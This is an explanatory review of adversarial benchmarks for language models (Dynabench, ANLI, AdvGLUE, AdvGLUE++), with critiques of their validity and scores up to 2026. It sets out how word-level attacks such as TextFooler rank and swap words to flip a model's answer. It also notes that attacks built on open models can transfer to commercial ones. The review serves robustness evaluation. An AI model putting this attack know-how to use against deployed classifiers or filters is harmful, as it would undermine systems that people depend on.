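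A related worry is that models may cycle between the same weaknesses. Writers might attack a model's handling of numbers until retraining fixes it but makes the model worse at negation, then attack negation until the model gets worse at numbers again. To detect this, Kiela and colleagues propose testing each new model on all earlier rounds, perhaps giving the older ones less weight. They also claim that writers will eventually find and remove any bias. This is optimistic, because even after 20 rounds on just ten passages, Wallace and colleagues' best model scored 84.4% on a test written by experts, while people scored 93.2%.

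If the test keeps changing, last year's score can't be compared with this year's. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers already accept this, since their annual competition uses new texts each time. Hosting the models helps more, because researchers can then score an old model on a new round. *Dynaboard*, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, describes an addition to the platform that runs submitted models for this purpose.

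Such a comparison can still be unfair to the target model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test made of one model's errors rewards models for being "different without being better". Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary items wrong and model B gets 120 wrong, including 30 of the same ones. On a test made of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although B is the worse model. The test leaves out B's other 90 errors. It also leaves out skills that A has already mastered, so a later model could lose them without anyone noticing.

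Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, with more careful labels, wider coverage and enough items to detect small differences. But they see a place for occasional competitions in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how difficult that was. This avoids the problem in the example, because A and B would each face writers who could see that model's answers. Researchers can use Dynabench in the same way if they give every model its own writers and compare the error rates, instead of scoring every model on A's mistakes. However, they then have to pay for a separate round of writing for each model.

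Cost is already a concern. Kiela and colleagues estimate that an ANLI example costs about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. If the $1.00 is an average over all submitted examples, each confirmed model error cost about $10.50, since 9.52% of ANLI submissions produced one. Against a model with an error rate of 1%, each would cost about $100. Kiela and colleagues hope that adversarial datasets will justify the expense by lasting longer. ANLI's history supports this to some extent. Models soon passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, which came out the same year, whereas all eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested still got many ANLI items wrong.

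The method is also harder to use when a model produces a summary or a free-text answer, because there is no label to compare with the writer's. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning the task into multiple choice or asking the writer whether the answer is good enough. The second option creates a conflict of interest if the writer earns a bonus for each failure, so it is even more important for other people to check.

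### Training on the examples

Dynabench's designers wanted the examples to improve models as well as test them. Encouragingly, in the hate speech work, accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular weaknesses, rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the last. But Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck may not be a fully independent test, because in the second round the researchers gave the annotators a list of known weaknesses similar to those it covers.

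In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the groups saw the same pool of Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained models on equally large sets of questions. The table gives RoBERTa's results for the BERT group, as the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

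| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of adversarial writers' questions | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues' questions written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, also adversarial) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA (news) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
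| TriviaQA (trivia) | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa on other adversarial tests but mostly hurt it elsewhere. After training on the questions that fooled BERT, RoBERTa did worse on 11 of the 12 datasets from other sources. Training on the random sample of the same writers' questions, which included ones that didn't fool BERT, did much less harm. RoBERTa then did worse on nine of the 12, usually by less than five points.

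A change in the mix of questions may explain part of this. Writers facing BERT asked fewer questions beginning with "who" or "when", probably because they saw that it answered those well. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT gets too few of the ordinary questions that make up most other tests.

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round, and Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefit takes longer to appear. Their own 20 rounds support this. After the first four, the model trained on ordinary examples was still the most accurate on the experts' test, but its progress soon levelled off. By the end, the model trained on examples written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still consider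 them better value because more ordinary ones would have added little.

However, the experts' test uses the same ten passages as the training data. On HANS and MNLI, which use other texts, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as the original model. Many rounds made the model better at reading these passages, but there is no sign that it became more robust in general. The two experiments give developers reason to mix adversarial examples with ordinary ones and to keep the writers' failed attempts. This applies only to training data, since examples in a test set can reveal a weakness whether or not training on them fixes it.

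### From four tasks to a shared platform

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file that lists the inputs, outputs and measures the researchers want. The software uses the file to build the pages for writing and checking examples, and to set up model hosting. To start a new round, the researchers upload new texts and begin collecting examples (Facebook AI, 2021).

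By 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, 559,229 examples and 5,595 crowd workers. It had also expanded beyond English text to include image tasks and a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs. But it had run only 38 rounds of data collection. If the first four tasks account for 13 of them, as in the 2021 table, the other 20 tasks averaged little more than one round each. Some of these tasks, including the translation competition, used the platform only to score models. Even so, few teams seem to have used it to renew a test several times, as it was built to do.

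Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its hardware benchmarks and, more recently, for a jailbreak benchmark. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition on dataset quality. Kiela and colleagues' original code repository now links to the MLCommons version.

None of this shows that anyone is still collecting new rounds in 2026, so a tester should check for recent activity before relying on the website. The code is open source, so a tester could also run a private copy and recruit writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Either way, the tester would need to supply a current model, because the original targets were mostly versions of RoBERTa.

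### Renewing a test without writers

Researchers can keep a test new more cheaply by using recent material, as *DecodingTrust* did with news and *CLINIC* with drug names, by filling in templates, as with CheckList, or by having a language model write the items, as in *VAULT*.

| Method | What makes the items new | Where the labels come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write against the model | Writers respond to its latest answers | The writer, confirmed by other people | Expensive, and more so as models improve |
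| Release date | The events or texts are recent | Records or human labelling | Recent items may be easy |
| Rule or template | A program changes names, numbers or wording | The rule | Tests only what its author thought of |
| Language model | The model writes new items on request | Other language models, or people | The writer and judges may share the tested model's blind spots |

A release date is the best protection against a model having memorised the answers, but it doesn't make the questions harder. It also makes scores from different months hard to compare, because one month's news may be easier to guess than another's. A template can quickly produce thousands of correctly labelled items, but if its author publishes it, developers can train on its output. The hate speech team saw how easily a model learns to classify sentences that differ in only one word.

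A language model can also adapt to its target by generating many candidates and keeping those that fool the target, but it is less likely than a person to write something outside the patterns that language models share. In the last of Wallace and colleagues' 20 rounds, a worker who had read a passage about the scientist Michael Faraday fooled the retrained model with the statement that he "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". A template would have produced that statement only if its author had already thought of counting relatives.

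When no person writes or checks the items, there is also no direct evidence that people can answer them. Testers can get that evidence fairly cheaply by asking several people to label a sample. Alternatively, a language model can make suggestions while a person decides what to submit. Thrush and colleagues mention a later question-answering project on Dynabench that gave its writers this kind of help.

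## Generating adversarial examples automatically, with AdvGLUE

People are good at finding new ways to fool a model, but they are slow and expensive. A program can attack thousands of sentences for little more than the cost of running the model, but it can't check whether an altered sentence still means the same thing, so some of its apparent successes are not model errors. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and paid people to check most of the results. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, tests robustness to attacks and also provides evidence of how often automatic attacks produce invalid examples.

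### How a word-level attack works

A word-level attack swaps words in an existing test item until the model changes its answer. This invented example shows roughly how TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, works. A model labels the sentence "The acting is a joy to watch" as positive with a probability of 95%.

1. **Rank the words.** The program removes each word $w$ from the text $x$ in turn and measures how far the probability $p$ of the correct label $y$ falls:

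$$\text{importance}(w) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

If removing "joy" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the importance of "joy" is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Removing "the" barely changes the probability, so its importance is close to 0.

2. **Find substitutes.** The program represents each word by a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word usually appears. It then picks up to 50 words whose numbers are similar to those for "joy", such as "delight" and "glee".
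3. **Try them.** With "delight" the probability is 90%, and with "glee" it is 70%. Neither changes the model's answer, so the program keeps "glee" and moves on to the next most important word, "watch".
4. **Stop when the answer changes.** Replacing "watch" with "observe" lowers the probability to 45%, and the model now answers "negative". If the program runs out of words first, the attack fails.

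"The acting is a glee to observe" is odd English, but most readers would still call it positive. The method can also make a much worse substitution, replacing a word with its opposite, because opposites often appear in the same contexts.

AdvGLUE's other word-level attacks find their substitutes differently. TextBugger makes typing errors, such as swapping two letters or replacing "o" with "0". BERT-ATTACK hides a word and replaces it with one that BERT predicts. Because BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from opposites, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove the opposites. SememePSO uses HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, and searches for the best combination of swaps. CompAttack combines all these kinds of change and uses the model's internal calculations to keep the number of changed words small.

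### Sentence-level and human-written items

Sentence-level attacks either rewrite a sentence or add something irrelevant to it. SCPN paraphrases the sentence to fit a common grammatical pattern. T3 alters the numbers that represent the sentence inside a language model, then turns them back into text. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rules, which don't always produce sensible English. One rule turned "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" into a sentence that begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film".

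The distracting additions are web addresses, user names and empty statements such as "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The second statement adds a negation to the hypothesis without changing its relation to the premise, so a model that relies on the negation shortcut in NLI datasets may answer "contradiction".

The human-written items come from four existing resources. AdvGLUE takes NLI pairs from ANLI, items about numbers from the NLI stress tests, and items about negation and time from CheckList. One CheckList sentence reads "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." AdvSQuAD supplies sentences that look like answers to a question but aren't. For a question about the day of the Super Bowl, one such sentence gives the date of a made-up "Champ Bowl". Unlike the word-level attacks, which test whether a model still understands easy text after a small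 change, most of these items test whether it understands something difficult.

### From altered sentences to a test set

Wang and colleagues started from the public development sets of SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI, with a sample of 1,000 items from each of the larger ones. They ran the attacks against three target models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. The altered items then had to pass several checks:

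- **Transferability.** An item that fooled one target model also had to fool the other two.
- **Small changes.** A word-level attack could change no more than 15% of the words. In a six-word sentence, even one change is too many. For rewritten sentences, the researchers kept the versions that a similarity score rated closest to the originals.
- **Agreement.** Five crowd workers labeled each remaining item, and at least four had to choose the same label.
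- **The original label.** The label they agreed on had to be the one the item had before the attack.

To qualify, the crowd workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice items correctly. Of 100 candidates per task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

About 90% of the items went into a test set, which the researchers kept hidden, and the rest into a public development set. The test set has 4,978 items:

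| Kind of item | Methods | Test items | Went through the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed words | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 | Yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 | Yes |
| Added distractions | Stress tests, CheckList | 1,013 | No |
| Human-written | ANLI, stress tests, CheckList, AdvSQuAD | 747 | No |

More than a third of the test set therefore did not go through the checks. Wang and colleagues argue that these items are either valid by design or had already been checked by people. This is reasonable for "and true is true", but ANLI's labels are sometimes debatable, as its own verifiers showed.

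### Attack success rate and filter rate

The attack success rate (ASR) covers only items that the model got right before the attack, since an attack can't take credit for an error that was already there:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{items right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{items right before the attack}}$$

The curated ASR has the same denominator but counts only the successes that pass all the checks. The filter rate is the share of successes that the checks remove:

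$$\text{filter rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{curated ASR}}{\text{ASR}}$$

TextFooler had an ASR of 95.38% on SST-2 and a curated ASR of 8.97%, so the filter rate is 1 − 8.97 / 95.38 = 90.6%. The next table applies these rates, which are averages over the three target models, to 1,000 sentences that a model labeled correctly before the attack.

| Stage | Sentences |
|---|---|
| TextFooler changes the model's answer | 954 |
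| Removed because the other two models were not both fooled | −606 |
| Removed because too many words changed | −105 |
| Removed because fewer than four of five people agreed | −101 |
| Removed because people agreed on a different label | −52 |
| Left for AdvGLUE | 90 |

Neither rate estimates how vulnerable a model is to a real attacker. The ASR is too high because it counts sentences whose meaning has changed. The curated ASR is probably too low, since a spammer who wants to get past one company's filter doesn't need the message to fool two others. Wang and colleagues conclude from the curated rates, all below 11%, that most attacks are not effective at producing high-quality examples. But most of the examples in the table failed because they didn't transfer to other models, which is not a measure of their quality.

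### Are 90% of generated examples invalid?

The same problem affects the best-known claim in *Adversarial GLUE*. According to the abstract, around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. But the main text explains that 60% to 80% were removed because they didn't transfer or changed too many words, before any person had judged them. A breakdown in the appendix shows how many of the successful word-level attacks each kind of check removed. These are averages over the five attacks:

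| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 68% |

People reviewed only about a fifth of the generated examples and rejected 53% to 71% of those, which is 10% to 14% of all the examples. The higher rate is the better estimate of how often the attacks spoil an item.

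Even this range may be a misleading estimate for all generated examples. Items that failed the 15% limit had more changed words, so more of them were probably invalid. The transferability check, however, may remove valid items more often than invalid ones. If a swap really turns a positive review into a negative one, all three models should change their answers, and the invalid item will pass. An item that exploits a quirk of one model is more likely to fail, although its label may be correct.

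The agreement rule also rejects some items that have nothing wrong with them. Qualified workers labeled 80.4% of unaltered MNLI items correctly. If their mistakes were independent, at least four of five would choose the correct label with a probability of

$$0.804^5 + 5 \times 0.804^4 \times 0.196 = 0.75$$

About a quarter of ordinary MNLI items would therefore fail the check without any attack. For SST-2, where workers were right 89.2% of the time, about 9% would fail. The attacks must have caused most, but not all, of the rejections.

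Typo attacks produced far fewer unusable sentences than synonym attacks. On SST-2, people rejected 63% of the sentences from TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which adds typos. A reader can usually recover the original word from a typo, whereas a wrong synonym replaces it with a different word. Developers who can't afford human checking should therefore trust results from typo attacks more than those from synonym attacks.

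The checks did not catch every mislabeled example. One published example from QQP began with two questions that are not equivalent, one about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the other about learning it at 24. SCPN's paraphrase of the first is "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean nearly the same thing, but the official label is still "not equivalent", so a model that answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

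Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the checked items. They measured this by comparing one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label of the same five workers. At least four of the five had agreed on every item, so the expected accuracy was at least 80%. New workers might do worse, which makes this a poor baseline for comparing models with people.

### The scores of 2021

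The following averages cover all five tasks. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are training methods meant to make models more robust.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
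| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |

The training methods made little difference. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. Wang and colleagues call both SMART and FreeLB particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but FreeLB raised its score by only 0.26 points.

Most of these scores are very low. A program that ignored the text and always gave each task's most common label would average about 50 under AdvGLUE's scoring, roughly the same as RoBERTa. As with ANLI, though, these scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. They also don't measure how often attacks succeed, because the checked items exclude every failed attack.

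RoBERTa's score also shows that some of these failures depend on chance. Every checked item had fooled the RoBERTa model used as a target, so that model would score 0% on them. The RoBERTa model in the table was trained with a different random seed, and it got 57% of the items with typing errors right. Many of the target model's errors on those items were therefore probably specific to one training run.

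Wang and colleagues give ELECTRA's fall from 93.16 to 41.69 as their example in the introduction. They also use it to answer Bowman and Dahl's objection that such tests reward models for making different errors. ELECTRA was not a target, but it scored below RoBERTa, which suggests that the items reveal weaknesses that different models share.

The scores for individual tasks make this a weak argument. ELECTRA did slightly better than RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Its low average comes entirely from MNLI, where it scored 14.6% and 20.2% on the two halves, and RTE, where it scored 23.0%. RTE has only two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers would have raised its score to 77%. ELECTRA may have had an unusual weakness on these tasks, but mixed-up label numbers would produce the same pattern. DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5, which were not targets either, all did better than RoBERTa.

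### Which attacks did most damage?

AdvGLUE also reports a separate score for each type of change. The first column of figures is the average for the ten models in the previous table.

| Type of change | Ten models | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words (TextFooler) | 54.9% | 65.1% |
| Typing errors (TextBugger) | 54.3% | 74.9% |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-ATTACK) | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| Substitutes from HowNet (SememePSO) | 54.8% | 65.3% |
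| Mixed changes (CompAttack) | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| Rewritten sentences | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| Added distractions | 36.4% | 47.2% |
| CheckList | 39.5% | 45.1% |
| Stress tests on numbers | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| ANLI | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| AdvSQuAD | 39.1% | 54.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to human-written examples. But the ANLI items and number problems belong to MNLI, where random guessing gives 33% accuracy instead of 50%. The AdvSQuAD result comes from 57 items, all with the same label. The low ANLI score is also unsurprising, since people wrote those items to fool BERT and RoBERTa.

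The result for distractions is more informative, because a web address at the end of a sentence wouldn't change a reader's judgment of it, yet these additions caused more errors than any word-level attack. The word-level attacks differ little on average, but their effects depend on the type of model. Typing errors were the least harmful word-level change for DeBERTa but among the most harmful for BERT, which got only 32.0% of those items right.

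### AdvGLUE++

By 2023 AdvGLUE's target models were out of date, so *DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++. It applied five word-level attacks to items from the same GLUE tasks, targeting the open chat models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting examples.

| Target models for the attacks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 67.4% | 78.2% |
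| Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Both models did much worse on the new items. One explanation is that attacks transfer better between similar models, and Alpaca and Vicuna are closer to GPT-4 than BERT is. If so, someone without access to a commercial model's internals could develop attacks on a free model and use them against the commercial one.

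Another explanation is that many of the new labels are wrong. *aiXamine* counts 38,054 items in AdvGLUE++. Running five attacks against three models on about 5,100 source items takes roughly 77,000 attempts, so about half produced an item. In AdvGLUE, a typical attack succeeded and passed all the checks on only 2% to 7% of the items that the target model had originally got right, so AdvGLUE++ can't have gone through checks nearly as strict.

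The results for QQP also suggest wrong labels. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on QQP in AdvGLUE but 23.1% on the items built against Alpaca, far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 24.6%. Changing one word in one of two equivalent questions can easily change its meaning, which makes the original label wrong.

On SST-2, where one changed word is less likely to reverse the answer, GPT-4 scored 77.2% on the Alpaca items and GPT-3.5 scored 64.9%. Typing errors, the changes that people rejected least often in AdvGLUE, were also the least successful attack in AdvGLUE++. When built against Alpaca, they succeeded against the two GPT models about 30% of the time, compared with 42% to 56% for the other attacks. The other attacks may have done better because some of their labels are wrong, but newer models may also be good at reading typos. Someone would have to relabel a sample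 to find out how many labels are wrong.

At least some of the errors are real. In one example from *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 changed its judgment of a film review after an attack replaced "experienced" with "skilled".

### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

*aiXamine* has run both benchmarks on many recent models. It misleadingly lists GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5", Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5" and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash as "Gemini 3". These are smaller, cheaper versions, so their scores are weak evidence of how each company's strongest model would do. The averages below give the five tasks equal weight, and GPT-4o is included as an older reference point.

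| Model | AdvGLUE, average | AdvGLUE++, average | AdvGLUE++, QQP | AdvGLUE++, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 68.9% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 67.1% | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 55.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.9% | 61.7% | 55.6% | 43.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% | 45.7% |
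| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

On AdvGLUE, all seven models are well above the best score from 2021, though the items and scoring differ slightly. There is still room for improvement, especially on MNLI, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 53.7% and GPT-4o 50.4%. But *aiXamine* doesn't report scores on the unaltered versions of the same items, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attacks caused. (It even describes AdvGLUE as "clean conditions" in comparison with AdvGLUE++, although both consist of adversarial items.)

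The AdvGLUE++ scores for RTE add to the doubts about its labels. These models scored 84% to 96% on RTE in AdvGLUE, but in AdvGLUE++ they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A few changed words are unlikely to reduce models that do this well on RTE to guessing.

*aiXamine*'s AdvGLUE test is also small, with 576 items, the same number as the public development set without half of its MNLI items. Only 78 are from QQP, so one answer changes the QQP score by 1.3 points. For a five-task average of around 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.4 points, and the differences between Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B fall within it.

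In *aiXamine*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6% on the two benchmarks combined, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary version. *aiXamine* attributes the low score to a training method that made the model overconfident and therefore sensitive to small changes in its input.

However, random guessing would score between 33% and 50% on these tasks. A score of 2.6% suggests that the model seldom gave a usable answer, perhaps because it ignored the required format or ran out of space while reasoning. The model also scored only 10.0% on *DecodingTrust*'s restyled film reviews, where guessing would score 50%. Running it on unaltered GLUE items would show whether the attacks contributed to its failure.

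Researchers also use AdvGLUE++ to test how compressing a model to save memory affects its robustness. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, report that compression generally made Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models more robust. They measure robustness by how much accuracy drops from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, so compression could make a model look more robust just by lowering its GLUE score.

### Can testers still use the hidden test set?

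The AdvGLUE test set was originally hidden, so testers had to upload their model to a platform called CodaLab, which ran it on the test items. On 25 January 2024, the AdvGLUE website announced that anyone could download the test set with its labels, although an older paragraph on the same page still says that it is not public.

This makes the closure of CodaLab less important. CodaLab Competitions closed at the end of 2025, according to its successor Codabench, and stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, as Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*. AdvGLUE may have used a separate CodaLab service called Worksheets instead. The AdvGLUE team borrowed its submission instructions from the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, and Stanford NLP's *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* describes a SQuAD competition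 that ran on Worksheets. In any case, the AdvGLUE leaderboard shows no entry after July 2022, when the top score was 65.45%. Only two of its 12 entries came from outside the University of Illinois, where several of AdvGLUE's authors worked.

The download improves on the old system by including unaltered GLUE items and naming the attack behind each altered one, so a tester can measure each attack's effect separately. Its 4,978 items also give more precise results than the development set.

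However, newer models may have seen the answers in their training data. This was already a risk before 2024, because the original sentences and labels come from GLUE's public development sets. The checks kept only altered items whose label had stayed the same, so a model that had memorized the original sentence could recognize it despite a typo and answer correctly. Testers who need unseen items can use TextAttack to run several of the same attacks on new sentences. People would then need to check the results, since more than half of the altered sentences may be unusable.

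## Running these benchmarks on models that answer prompts

ANLI and AdvGLUE date from a time when researchers mostly tested classifiers they had trained on the task. Such a classifier has one output per label, so it always gives a valid answer. It has also learned, from thousands of examples, how the dataset distinguishes labels such as neutral and contradiction. A chat model gets an instruction and replies in text, so its score also depends on how the tester explains the labels and interprets the reply.

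### The instruction and the reply

For NLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show the model the premise and hypothesis and ask, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" They then ask for a one-word answer and list the three labels. The prompt doesn't explain how certain an entailment has to be, whereas the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had definitions and examples.

Testers can add a few solved examples to the prompt. Madaan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with six base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Without examples, the models did poorly on most NLI datasets. A single example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. None of the models scored above 70% on ANLI's round 3 development set. Examples make less difference to some newer base models. With five examples, OLMo 3 32B improved from 56.8% to 60.8%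 on round 3 and did slightly worse on MNLI.

The reply can also cause errors unrelated to inference. If a model writes, "Nothing here contradicts the premise, but it doesn't follow either, so neutral," a program that looks for the first label-like word will record a contradiction. To avoid this, the tester can choose whichever of the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" the model gives the highest probability. This always produces a valid label, but some companies don't provide these probabilities. Hosted models can also refuse an item. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, a provider's content filter blocked up to 0.5% of the MNLI and ANLI items, which they counted as errors.

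### ChatGPT on AdvGLUE and ANLI in 2023

Early prompted models did badly on ANLI. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 34.5% on round 3 and FLAN, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 47.0%. Guessing would score 33.3% on average.

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues (a different team from AdvGLUE's) tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and nine other models. AdvGLUE's test set was still hidden, so they used the public development items. For ANLI, they used the round 3 test set. The table shows what they call the attack success rate, in percent, for some of the models.

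| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of items* | *148* | *78* | *121* | *148* | *81* | *1,200* |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-J | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
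| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

These figures are almost certainly plain error rates. The study's appendix adopts AdvGLUE's attack success rate, which covers only items that the model got right before the attack, although the formula as printed divides by zero whenever the model got the original wrong. That measure can't apply to ANLI, whose items have no unaltered originals. On AdvGLUE, ChatGPT's figures match whole numbers of errors out of *all* the items: 59/148 = 39.9% on SST-2, 39/121 = 32.2% on MNLI and 20/81 = 24.7% on RTE. Nearly all the other models' figures do too. If the denominator left out the items that a model had originally got wrong, so many matches would be a remarkable coincidence. (The row for random guessing doesn't help, because a guesser would get the same figures under either definition.)

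ChatGPT got 44.7% of the ANLI round 3 items right, about the same as RoBERTa in 2019 after training on ANLI. Its average accuracy on the five AdvGLUE tasks was 70.1%, close to the 71.1% that *aiXamine* reports for GPT-4o and well below the 85.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are rough because there are so few items, and on QQP the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the models did little better than guessing and that this vulnerability is a major threat to applications. But they didn't test the models on unaltered items, so we can't tell whether the attacks fooled a model or it couldn't follow the instruction.

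GPT-J and BLOOM have identical error rates on all six tests, even though different groups built them and BLOOM is almost 30 times larger. This would happen if both models gave the same label to every input in a test. Their error rate on ANLI is 66.5% (798 of 1,200), almost exactly the two-thirds that a constant answer would get wrong if the three labels were equally common. A copying mistake in the table could also explain the identical rows, but Flan-T5 has the same figures on QQP, QNLI and RTE, which fits a constant answer better. If the models did give constant answers, these error rates don't measure robustness to attacks.

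For out-of-domain data, Wang and colleagues chose two datasets from 2022, which they believed was after ChatGPT's training data ended. One consisted of 331 product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart. ChatGPT and DeBERTa, a far smaller model, both scored 60.6 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The other dataset had 100 medical records, each with 50 possible diagnoses. ChatGPT scored highest, but with only 20.2. It tended to offer suggestions and advise seeing a doctor instead of naming one disease, which is sensible but lowers the score. Wang and colleagues had to process some models' replies by hand.

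### A preference for one answer

Newer models can also favour one label. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to two equivalent versions of the same problem. At some problem sizes, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" by default, so its answers matched 91% to 98% of the time but its accuracy was 50%.

Altering the text can create or strengthen a model's preference for one label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI items, and the share of items that received the model's most frequent answer rose from 52% to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 63% to 96% for Muse Glimmer 30B. Accuracy then falls partly because the model has less information and partly because it chooses one label more often.

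To separate the two effects, they use *centred accuracy*. For each answer $a$, they take the model's score $s(a)$, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that word, and subtract the average score of the same answer over all items in the test:

$$\text{centred score}(a) = s(a) - \bar{s}(a)$$

The answer with the highest centred score counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model's average scores across a test are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". On one item, it gives "yes" −0.5 and "no" −1.0, so its actual answer is "yes". Subtracting the averages gives centred scores of −0.1 for "yes" and +0.2 for "no", so the method counts the answer as "no" because the model favours "yes" less than usual on this item.

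The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so it can't leak them into the result. It works best when the labels are fairly balanced, because if nearly every correct answer were "yes", a strong lean towards "yes" would be right. Centred accuracy doesn't describe what users experience, because someone who sends the model a single question gets the uncorrected answer. Testers should therefore report raw accuracy as well.

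### Removing words that readers need

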